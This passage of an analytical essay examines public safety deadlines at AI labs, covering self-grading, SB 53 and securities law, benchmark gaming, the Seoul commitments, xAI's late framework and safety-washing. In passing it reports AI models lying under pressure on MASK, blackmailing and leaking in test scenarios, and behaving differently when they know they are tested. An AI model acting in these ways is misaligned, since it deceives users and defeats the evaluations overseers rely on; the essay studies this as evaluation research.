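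These evaluators mainly assess danger, so a company would have to ask them to check whether it met its deadlines too. They also depend on the company for access. An evaluator who could lose access after a harsh report has a reason to be lenient, unless the agreement guarantees access for a fixed period.

Governments could require companies to provide the evidence. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 discusses what evidence would help governments and the public follow the automation of AI research. OpenAI itself wrote in September that the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly. If regulators also specified how to measure that progress, OpenAI could no longer choose the definition when it announces the result.

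### What the law can punish

Announcing a research goal does not by itself create a legal duty to reach it. A company's legal liability depends more on whether it told the truth.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. So a company that sincerely aims for a safety result by 2027 and fails has not broken this rule, but one that falsely claims to have finished an important safety test might have. OpenAI's claim about its research intern probably falls outside the rule, because the claim is mostly about what the system can do.

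SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A firm commitment to a deadline would become legally binding if a company put it in that framework. But the company could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Companies also have some choice about which promises go into the legally required document. Anthropic's Roadmap is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized the compliance framework as a weaker alternative that puts no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. Because the Roadmap is outside the compliance framework, the legal duty to follow a published framework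 probably does not cover the Roadmap's dates. Even if it did, missing a date would be hard to treat as a violation, since Anthropic calls the dates goals that it may miss.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry the company more than the fine.

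US securities law could cost a company far more, but it protects investors, not the general public. Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, prohibits a company from misleading people about important facts in connection with the purchase or sale of its shares. The rule covers private companies such as OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones.

Statements about the future get more protection. A 1995 law, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, shields many companies from investors' lawsuits over plans and predictions if the statements came with meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew they were false. This protection does not cover private companies or a company's first sale of shares to the public, but courts have often protected predictions with specific warnings in those cases too. Missing an honest goal is not fraud, but a company could be liable if it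 announced a date after its own researchers had told it the date was impossible.

Announcing that a goal has been met is legally riskier than setting it. The 1995 law's protection for statements about the future, such as "We aim to have a research intern by September," does not extend to false claims about the present, such as "we have reached the goal." An investor would still have to show that the claim was false or misleading and that it mattered to the share price. That would be very difficult with a definition as loose as "well-defined research tasks under human direction," so a vague goal protects a company from lawsuits as well as from criticism.

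Anthropic has had to describe its safety work to investors since October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the document that US companies submit before first selling shares to the public. Buyers can sue over important false statements in it without proving that the company lied on purpose. That gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to warn about as many risks as possible and promise very little. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing.

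Mowshowitz found the filing much less bold than Anthropic's usual statements about safety. He thought it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. As he read it, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would slow down AI development only if the whole industry did. None of his ten main takeaways concerns a safety goal with a target date.

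A month later, Anthropic on its own delayed training its next model. Investors who had relied on Mowshowitz's reading would have expected less caution than Anthropic showed. Securities law effectively discourages false promises, but it may also discourage companies from putting sincere, ambitious safety goals in the document where a false statement could cost them the most.

### The case for letting organizations grade themselves

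The best argument for self-grading is that insiders have the data. OpenAI can examine thousands of its researchers' real tasks, including confidential ones, while Kirgis and colleagues needed experts, days of reviewing and thousands of dollars to study two papers. Insiders also know what the organization meant by the goal. An outside judge who misunderstood the goal could fail a useful project or pass a useless one.

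Outsiders can also dispute a published grade. Gear Live based most of its criticism of OpenAI on figures and admissions in OpenAI's own announcement, including the high rate of human intervention. A company that only wanted praise could have left those out. Anthropic's log of its Roadmap goals and its account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments also give critics specific claims to challenge.

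But outsiders can dispute only what the organization discloses. They can point out that OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes and ask how an AI system judged success, but they cannot examine the excluded tasks to count the failures or check the AI system's grading for mistakes. Self-grading works much better if the organization publishes the test before it knows the result and lets somebody else check part of the grading.

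An embedded evaluator could do that check with little work by picking 30 graded tasks at random and reviewing them by hand. If 10% of the company's grades were wrong, the chance of finding at least one error would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The company would keep its data confidential, and outsiders would learn whether its grades were roughly accurate.

OpenAI still has more than a year to arrange a similar test for its March 2028 goal, an automated researcher that delivers large projects on its own. Such a system should be able to pass the kind of test Kirgis and colleagues designed, which other researchers can repeat with new unpublished papers. OpenAI could announce now how many papers it will use, who will choose and grade them, and what score would count as failure.

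## Whether deadlines favor work that is easy to show

An organization can meet its deadline and pass an honest check but still have spent the year on the wrong work. Outsiders can check a prototype or a test score far more easily than they can check whether a team understands its problem better than before. If public credit goes to work that outsiders can check, researchers have a reason to do more of that work and less of other work.

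### How a reward for one task draws effort from another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when a person has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers according to their students' test scores, the teachers may work harder at the basic skills on the tests, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Critics of such schemes preferred a fixed salary, and Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when the critics are right. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same time.

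Holmstrom and Milgrom also applied this reasoning to deadlines. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward the builder for finishing on time, but contracts for remodeling a home rarely do, even though delays are common and very disruptive. They attribute the difference to commercial construction being more standardized, which lets the buyer specify the quality and check it. A homeowner who pays for speed may get a builder who finishes on time but neglects details and gives no helpful advice. If those unmeasured things are essential, the best contract in their model has no bonus for speed. This result assumes the builder will do some work without a bonus, as most safety researchers surely would.

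Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that homeowners may also avoid such deadlines because they often change the design halfway through. As with home remodeling, the quality of AI safety research is hard to check and its plans change.

A numerical example shows how large the loss can be. A safety team has one unit of effort. It spends *d* on deliverables that it can promise by a date and *x* on exploratory work. The value of its work for safety is √*d* + 2√*x*. The square roots mean that each extra bit of effort on the same kind of work adds less than the one before, and the 2 makes exploration more valuable. The best split is *d* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.8, where shifting a little effort either way gains nothing.

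Now the company announces deadlines for the deliverables, and meeting them brings the team praise and promotions worth an extra 3√*d*. The researchers care about safety as much as before, so they maximize the total, 4√*d* + 2√*x*, by choosing *d* = 0.8. The table also includes a milder case in which the public credit is worth only √*d*.

| Public credit | Effort on deliverables | Effort on exploration | Value for safety | Loss |
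|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.24 | None |
| √*d* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.12 | 5% |
| 3√*d* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.79 | 20% |

A deadline may also make the team work harder, which could make up for the loss. With the larger credit, total effort would have to rise by about 56% to do so, which would turn a 40-hour week into more than 62 hours. With the smaller credit, it would have to rise by 11%, to about 44 hours. The experiments on goals suggest that deadlines bring a modest benefit for complex work, so a deadline is more likely to help overall when the credit for meeting it is small.

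These numbers are invented, and the example ignores several things that matter in practice. It assumes that the team knows how much its exploration is worth, but real researchers can explore for a year without realizing that they have learned nothing. The two kinds of work may also help each other, since people who build a prototype often discover which of their ideas were wrong. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the case for rewarding the measurable task is stronger when the tasks help each other in this way. A manager can also reserve part of the week for exploration, regardless of what the public rewards.

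### Karnofsky's criticism of Anthropic's earlier policy

Karnofsky argues that some requirements in earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy similarly distorted the company's safety work. Most of his examples concern security.

One requirement was a security standard that Anthropic had to reach before its models became too capable. Karnofsky thinks it usefully led the company to build up its security staff and abilities. But much of the work went into a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights, the huge set of numbers needed to run it. He considers these limits a fairly good bet but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

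Employees disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought Anthropic had to stop theft by technically sophisticated employees who had permission to use the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company would probably meet even without the limits on outgoing data.

He has similar doubts about the filters against chemical and biological weapons. The policy pushed Anthropic toward very strong protection on a few topics, and he isn't sure this was better than moderate protection on many. He also warns that people who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

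These requirements were commitments tied to what the models could do, not research goals with dates. Missing one was supposed to mean a pause in development, so they probably affected people's priorities more than a Roadmap date does. Karnofsky was also explaining why he had replaced the old policy, which gave him a reason to emphasize its faults. But he had helped develop the original idea, and people rarely exaggerate the flaws in their own designs.

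He concluded that public goals work well if they are ambitious, achievable and very likely to remain worthwhile. While drafting the Roadmap, Anthropic's staff asked when they might regret a goal because the same people could have reduced risk more by doing something else. They also set a public goal for unglamorous security improvements, and Anthropic later postponed part of a more exciting security project to work on them, which suggests that public goals don't always favor showy work.

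### When the target is a test score

Scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, are tempting targets for public deadlines. A company could promise that its next model will score 90% on a test of truthfulness by December, and anyone with access to the model could check. But the score may rise for reasons that have little to do with safety.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study now mainly of historical interest, examined how closely safety benchmarks tracked general ability. It combined the results of 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical.

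Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and 82% for a test of everyday ethical judgment. A company could therefore have met a deadline to improve either score by training a bigger model, which it was probably going to do anyway.

On other benchmarks, more capable models were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and they were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The formula could matter as much as the topic. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of scoring whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%.

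More recent studies have found a less reliable link between capability and good safety scores, especially for AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025. Models that knew more were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but somewhat worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Knowledge made almost no difference to how well they resisted jailbreaks. The link with blackmail and leaks weakened when Wang and colleagues added more models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) also reports that on several benchmarks the more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

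There are other ways to get a good score without making anything safer. One of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earns 0.69 out of 1, which is more than five of the 21 models they tested scored. A company that had promised a score of 0.65 by December could therefore meet its deadline with a program that labels every record unsafe.

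A company can also choose the benchmark that suits it. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but it was the worst at recognizing harmless records, getting only 4% of them right. Its good score may be partly due to incompetence, because the harmful-task test counts a failed attempt as safe.

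The problem extends well beyond agents. For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. This could mean that the tests are bad, or that they measure different but legitimate parts of a broad idea such as bias. The accuracy score from BBQ, a bias test, is harder to excuse because it correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

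A score can also direct attention to dangers that researchers already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks specified in advance. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A team rushing to raise such a score has little reason to look for dangers the benchmark doesn't test for, and may fix ten trivial failures before one serious one.

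None of the best-known deadlines at OpenAI and Anthropic is for reaching a benchmark score, so these studies are a warning about how to write goals, not evidence that deadlines have done harm. The closest case is Anthropic's goal of matching its bug bounty with automated red-teaming. This was a better target than most benchmarks because finding more holes in the filters is useful in itself. Anthropic reports that its system took one or two days to match results that had taken the bounty weeks or months.

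Even so, the comparison was a proxy for Anthropic's larger aim of staying ahead of government-backed attackers, who may be much more skilled than people looking for a reward. The published comparison also covers only the filters for biological weapons, although the goal mentioned both biological and chemical weapons.

### Which goals get dates

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers four areas, and its archive of past goals often includes the larger purpose behind a dated task. The table compares these tasks with their purposes.

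| Area | What Anthropic set a date for | Larger aim, with no date |
|---|---|---|
| Security | An inventory, a cost analysis and a prototype | Unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers |
| Misuse | Automated red-teaming that matches the bug bounty | Staying ahead of government-backed attackers |
| Alignment | Checks of training data, and published assessments of Claude | Released models that rarely commit serious violations of Claude's Constitution |
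| Policy | A set of proposals | Effective management of AI risks worldwide |

In every area, Anthropic sets a deadline for something it can produce, but not for the effect it hopes to have. This is partly unavoidable, because a company can finish a policy proposal by July but can't make governments adopt it.

Companies sometimes set dates for larger results too, as with OpenAI's four-year plan for superintelligence and Amodei's interpretability goal. But those dates were much further away when they were announced, and nobody had settled how to tell whether the companies had met their goals. A researcher deciding what to do this month is therefore more likely to feel pressure from a report due in six weeks than from a breakthrough due in four years.

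A more innocent explanation is that organizations set dates only for work they can predict. Anthropic meant its Roadmap goals to be achievable, and promising a discovery by a certain day would be irresponsible. Reports and prototypes are easier to predict and to show than discoveries, so most of the dated goals fit either explanation.

The exceptions are more informative. Anthropic set a date for automated red-teaming, which was easy to check but hard to predict, since the company had only moderate confidence in it. Predictability therefore can't have been its only test. Anthropic also set a date for using interpretability to learn things about its models that behavioral tests would miss. That was hard to predict and hard to check, so it fits neither explanation. Anthropic has since retired the alignment goal that included it. The company apparently also considers whether a date would help,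 since it decided against setting a second one for data retention.

With so few cases, the innocent explanation probably accounts for most of Anthropic's choices. The danger remains, however, because the multitask problem doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Even if a company sets a date for a report only because it knows how long reports take, the public date gives managers a reason to move a researcher from an open-ended question to the unfinished report.

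To find out whether deadlines favor work that is easy to show, outsiders would need to know how researchers' use of time changed after an announcement. A company could publish the share of each safety team's hours spent on goals with deadlines, starting from a few months before it set them. If exploratory work fell from 60% of hours to 30% while total hours stayed the same, the deadlines would be the most likely cause. No company appears to have published such figures.

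### The case for measurable tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that many researchers need more pressure to show results. When the team changed direction in 2025, it argued that researchers can easily fool themselves about whether they are making progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a long-term goal and then a measurable proxy task that researchers can try on today's models.

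For example, the long-term goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when they know that someone is testing them. The proxy task would be to find a current model that does this and try to suppress the behavior. A proxy task is good if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the long-term goal.

The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders supports this advice. Its researchers predicted that a classifier built from the concepts these networks find would cope better with unfamiliar data, but when they tested this, it was mostly false. They learned more from tests like this than from months of making the networks more accurate, and they cut back their work on sparse autoencoders. They say they would have struggled to make that decision with any confidence without the tests.

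But measurement helped only once the researchers measured something connected to their purpose. Accuracy was measurable too, and the team could have announced in January 2024 that it would halve the networks' error by December, met the deadline, and still not known whether the networks were useful.

Even a good proxy task can become misleading. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a lie only when the model openly reasons that it should lie. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail against a model that deceives people more carefully. Researchers should therefore keep asking how their task might differ from what they care about, and replace it when it does.

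A public deadline makes it harder to replace a flawed task. Suppose a company promises that by December its lie detector will catch 95% of the lies in a published collection. In April its researchers discover that nearly all of those lies come with an open admission. They ought to find a better collection, but then the company would have to explain why it had abandoned a goal it was about to meet. It might well decide to finish the old task first.

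The DeepMind team uses short, internal time limits. A researcher explores freely for about two weeks and then looks for a proxy task to test any insights. If there isn't one, the researcher normally moves on or extends the time once. Ideally, someone from outside the project helps decide. A failure takes up two weeks and embarrasses nobody, so people have little reason to pick an easy question. The team accepts that some research needs longer.

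Members of the DeepMind team disagree about how much effort should go into purely curiosity-driven research. They concede that the most important discoveries may come from work that nobody could have planned, and they want part of the field to keep doing it. But they expect researchers to do too much of it because it is enjoyable. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the DeepMind team admires, takes a different view, finding objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful along the way.

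If Lindsey is right, an organization should explore first and announce a date only when it has something to test. It could also set a deadline for reporting results rather than for succeeding. For example, a company might promise to publish by June 30 how many planted flaws its interpretability tool finds, compared with the number found by people who only read the model's output. A disappointing result would also meet that deadline, so the researchers would have less reason to choose an easy test.

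Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest assigning the work that still has no date to different people. In their model, an employer should put the most measurable tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the rest in another, with weaker rewards. An AI company could likewise have one safety team that works to public dates and another that explores without them. This would protect the exploratory work only if managers did not reassign its researchers whenever the first team fell behind.

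## What a missed deadline costs and when an announcement is only publicity

A company can gain a reputation for safety by announcing a deadline, before anyone has done the work. Outsiders can learn something about the company's intentions from the announcement only if missing the deadline would hurt enough to deter companies that aren't serious from announcing one.

### When a deadline separates serious organizations from the rest

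Suppose an organization gains B in reputation by announcing a deadline and loses C if it misses. Its chance of success is p, so the announcement costs it (1 − p)C on average. It comes out ahead if

B > (1 − p)C.

Suppose B is 10 for every organization. A serious organization, with a plan and the staff to carry it out, has a 60% chance of success, so its average loss from failure is 0.4C and it gains from announcing if C is below 25. An unserious organization has a 10% chance of success, so its average loss is 0.9C and it gains only if C is below about 11.

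| Cost of missing (C) | Average cost to the serious organization | Average cost to the unserious one | Who announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | Both |
| 15 | 6 | 13.5 | Only the serious one |
| 30 | 12 | 27 | Neither |

If half of all organizations are serious and the penalty for missing a deadline (C) is 5, every organization announces deadlines, but only 35% of those deadlines are met. If C is 15, only the serious organizations announce deadlines, and they meet 60% of them. If C is 30, no organization risks announcing one.

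When C is 15, only serious organizations announce deadlines, so they miss them only because of bad luck or because the problem was too hard. Outsiders may therefore want to forgive them. But if outsiders always forgive missed deadlines, C falls and unserious organizations start announcing deadlines too.

A vague goal makes it much harder to distinguish a serious organization from an unserious one, because an organization that grades itself can nearly always claim success. Suppose the serious organization has a 95% chance of being able to claim success and the unserious one has a 90% chance. If C is between 100 and 200, which is 10 to 20 times the announcement's value, only the serious one will announce.

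Nobody can measure reputation in these units, but at the original chances of success, C has to be at least 1.1 times B, and past events give some idea of whether it is.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised that by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. The companies got credit immediately. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, calling the agreement "a world first" and promising that it would bring transparency and accountability.

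METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten were among the original sixteen, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia.

| Published by March 2025 | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| A framework | 10 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| A similar document | 2 | IBM, Samsung |
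| Neither | 4 | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

A stricter count by the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the sixteen companies had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarizes the results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

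The companies that missed the deadline apparently did not hurry afterward. In December 2025, ten months later, METR still listed the same twelve companies.

Even a framework published on time may contain little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The best earned about a third of the possible marks.

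These were promises to write documents, so they are an imperfect guide to research deadlines. A missing document is easy to see, and a company that fails to write one on time has almost certainly neglected it, whereas a company that misses a research deadline may have worked hard on a problem nobody could have solved in time. Outsiders therefore have more reason to punish a company for failing to publish a promised document than for failing to make a discovery. If they hardly punish missing documents, they will probably let most missed research deadlines pass too, although a goal as ambitious as solving alignment would get more attention.

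### xAI's late framework

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, met the Seoul deadline with a draft and a new promise. The draft, which xAI (2025) dated February 10, applied only to future models not yet in development. Many of its limits were placeholders, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" for a test of practical virology. xAI wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months," which meant by May 10.

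xAI had not published the framework by May 10, and by July critics were complaining online that it was overdue. That month xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless" (Fortune, 2025), but he was criticizing the missing report, not the late framework.

xAI finally published the framework on August 20, 102 days late. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out the delay but spent far more words on the contents. Its author thought that the biggest change from the draft was the loss of the proposed limits on test scores.

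xAI did commit to a few limits. One was that a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. In one example, the model has to promote the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. AI Lab Watch objected that 50% was far too high and that the test had little to do with the main danger, a model that acts honest until people trust it.

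About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of The Midas Project, reports that xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that losing control is, if anything, a bigger risk with models that carry out tasks on their own. The Information reported the violation after AI Lab Watch pointed it out.

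xAI's next framework arrived on time. xAI dated it December 30, 2025, two days before California's SB 53 began requiring large developers to publish one. The company therefore met a legal deadline after missing its own, although by December it already had the August version to work from.

The missed deadline appears to have brought xAI criticism from watchdogs and a few unfavorable articles. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on six areas of safety, dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. That hurt xAI's reputation, but it came a year later and the index covers much more than one late document. There is no public sign that xAI lost customers, investors or staff because of the missed date.

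### What companies paid for missing climate targets

AI companies have set too few safety deadlines for anyone to measure the average consequences of missing one, but many more companies have set dated targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with targets for 2020. About 61% met their targets and 9% (88 companies) missed them. The remaining 31% stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due. Some of these had switched to more ambitious goals. But among all the companies that stopped reporting, 63% of those whose results could be calculated would have missed their targets.

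The companies that missed their targets had no statistically significant drop in share price, environmental ratings or tone of news coverage, and no significant increase in shareholder pressure. Setting the targets had been followed by better coverage and higher ratings, but no significant rise in share prices. In the formula, B was positive and C was too small to detect.

The news media covered only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had openly admitted missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage at all of the targets that disappeared. In the earlier example, an average penalty of about 11 was enough to deter the unserious organization. If outsiders notice only three misses out of 88, the penalty for each one they notice has to be about 326, more than 30 times the original gain, to bring the average up to 11.

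Press coverage of their missed targets may have hurt Kraft Heinz and FedEx. After the articles, their shares did about 6% and 4% worse than expected over roughly two weeks, but two companies are far too few to rule out coincidence.

Journalists follow OpenAI and Anthropic much more closely than they follow most companies' emissions, so a famous AI deadline is less likely than an emissions target to pass unnoticed. The risk is greater for minor goals and for goals the company replaces with newer, more exciting ones.

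Jiang and colleagues contrast these results with what happens when a company misses an earnings target. Earlier studies found that its shares tend to fall and its chief executive may lose a bonus or even the job. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the established standards, enforcement and monitoring in financial reporting. They also suggest fixed dates for announcing the results of emissions targets, so that journalists and investors know when to look. An AI company could likewise name the day it will report whether it met a research goal.

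### Who bears the cost

**Staff and recruits.** Safety researchers do leave companies they have lost confidence in. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo gave this reason for resigning from OpenAI. But Superalignment's deadline was still three years away, so a missed deadline was not why he or the team's leaders left.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains that competition causes every leading AI company to underinvest in safety and that outsiders cannot see what is happening inside these companies. He does not mention a missed deadline. Employees probably learn little from one, since they already know how their company treats safety work. A missed deadline should matter more to recruits, who know less about the company,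 but no public data show that it has reduced applications.

**Customers and investors.** There appears to be no evidence that any AI company has lost sales or funding because it missed a safety deadline. Some investors may even reward a company for breaking a safety promise if that frees money for products. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the investors and computing suppliers behind leading AI companies will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns.

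**Regulators** might respond to broken promises with laws, which companies could not ignore as easily. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest companies have weakened important commitments before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. California's SB 53 requires the companies to publish safety frameworks, which was previously voluntary, but it still lets them decide what the frameworks contain, and its fines are tiny compared with their revenues. New rules also apply to companies that kept their promises, so the company that broke its promise bears only part of the burden.

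**Other safety organizations** may lose credibility when one organization misses a deadline. Suppose an unserious company has a 10% chance of meeting its deadline. If it misses, it loses 4, and ten other organizations lose 2 each because the public trusts the whole field less. The company gains 10 from the announcement and expects to lose 3.6, so it goes ahead. The others expect to lose a total of 18, so the announcement leaves the field as a whole worse off on average.

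Nobody has measured whether a missed deadline at one AI company makes people distrust the others. The emissions study hints at a related effect, since companies that set targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues think those companies may have noticed that nobody was punishing failure.

Organizations that care about safety may also have more to lose. Suppose a respected safety group would lose 30 by missing a deadline, while a company with a poor reputation would lose only 5. The safety group has a 60% chance of success, so its average loss from announcing is 12, and it stays quiet. The company has only a 10% chance, but its average loss is 4.5, so it announces. Outsiders who judge by the announcement would then favor the organization less likely to succeed.

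### The safety-washing charge

Safety-washing means misleading people about how much a company does for safety. The term is modeled on greenwashing. *Beware safety-washing* retells the classic example of greenwashing, in which a hotel asks guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment while it saves on laundry.

According to the essay, safety-washing leads people to work for or fund companies they would otherwise avoid, and makes the public feel safer than it should. It also weakens the incentive to do real safety work, because the company already has the credit. A company can safety-wash by setting up a safety team and publicizing it without giving it much power. Some critics would describe Superalignment this way, although its researchers did real work.

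A distant deadline is well suited to safety-washing because it is easy to announce, sounds more concrete than a promise to take safety seriously, and can't be missed for years. But without inside evidence, it is nearly impossible to prove that a company never meant to meet its deadline.

A more troubling version of the charge applies even when everyone is sincere. In July 2023, OpenAI told the public that superintelligent AI might be extremely dangerous and that nobody yet knew how to control it. The natural conclusion is that nobody should build it until somebody knows how to control it. But once the company gives a date for solving the problem, the problem looks like one more item on a schedule. Politicians can wait for the result instead of passing laws, and engineers with doubts can tell themselves that the safety team will finish in time. Meanwhile, the company keeps making its models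 more powerful. If the deadline passes without a solution, the dangerous system may already exist.

Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur, responded to the Superalignment announcement that month with an opinion piece in The Information headlined "OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead." He noted that one member of the new team called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team. Most companies that described a product's risks that way would not expect to carry on as usual.

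The charge partly fits Superalignment, because OpenAI's announcement did not make the training of more powerful models depend on the team's progress. The team could fail completely without slowing anything else down. But OpenAI would almost certainly have kept building more powerful models in 2023 without announcing a date. The date may have made that work look more acceptable without changing how much of it the company did. No one seems to have tested whether it made the work look more acceptable, for example by showing the four-year goal to only half of a survey's respondents and then asking all of them whether they support a pause.

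A company could avoid this charge by linking the two schedules. It could promise not to train a model above a certain level of ability until an outside panel agrees that the safety goal has been met, however late that is. Anthropic's early Responsible Scaling Policy had a link like this, which the company removed in February 2026.

Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute, saw that change as a sign that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She also argued that the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from today's chatbots. If she is right, even a deadline Anthropic meets could mislead the public, because it would show progress on the risks Anthropic had chosen to emphasize.

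### Replies to the charge

Companies that promise nothing can escape criticism that more open companies receive. The Midas Project's tracker could give an F only to companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. The Chinese company DeepSeek had not signed, so it had no promise to break. Similarly, critics could not have shown that Grok Code Fast 1 broke the rules if xAI had not published a number. If outsiders attack every broken promise and ignore companies that make none, the safest course for a company is to promise nothing.

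Critics can reduce this problem by grading what companies do as well as what they promise. The Future of Life Institute's index gave DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral failing grades, so DeepSeek's silence did not protect it there. But outsiders can grade only what they can see, and Benton warns that an AI company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

Supporters of public deadlines also argue that a company can gain trust by openly admitting that it missed one. Anthropic's record offers some support for this. The company has published changes to its safety goals, including a goal it retired unfinished, and it dropped its promise to pause. Yet it ranked first in the 2026 index, and the institute cited its "relatively strong transparency" as one reason. But its grade was only C+, and the index compares it with companies that may be doing worse. Some people also lost trust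 in Anthropic's commitments when it dropped the promise.

The emissions study is less encouraging, because the only failures that reached the news were those companies had admitted. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish honest companies more than those that hide their failures. Suppose an admitted miss harms a company by 8 units, while a hidden miss harms it by 30 if outsiders discover it. Hiding then does the company less expected harm whenever the chance of discovery is below about 27%. Watchdogs that list deadlines and check them when they fall due therefore help honest companies as well as the public.

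Admitting a setback has a benefit that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. When FedEx explained that a shortage of sustainable aviation fuel was making its emissions targets hard to reach, journalists and others in the industry began to examine the problem. A safety team that publicly describes a failed method could likewise save other teams from spending a year on it.

Forgiving every admitted miss would bring back the original problem, since an unserious company can write an apology too. It would be better to forgive organizations that can show records of their work, such as the experiments they ran, the methods that failed and the computing power they used. A group that tried hard will have these records, and they are difficult to fake without doing the work. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a documented failure and 30 for an undocumented one. A serious organization with a 60% chance of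 success then expects a penalty of 4 and can safely announce its deadline, while an unserious one with a 10% chance expects a penalty of 27 and has good reason not to.

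## What nonprofit research groups do about deadlines

Independent research groups rarely announce dates for research results, perhaps partly because a missed deadline could put a small nonprofit out of business, while it would cause OpenAI some embarrassment. They do set dates for hiring, fundraising and contests, and some accept conditions from their funders.

### How a nonprofit's position differs

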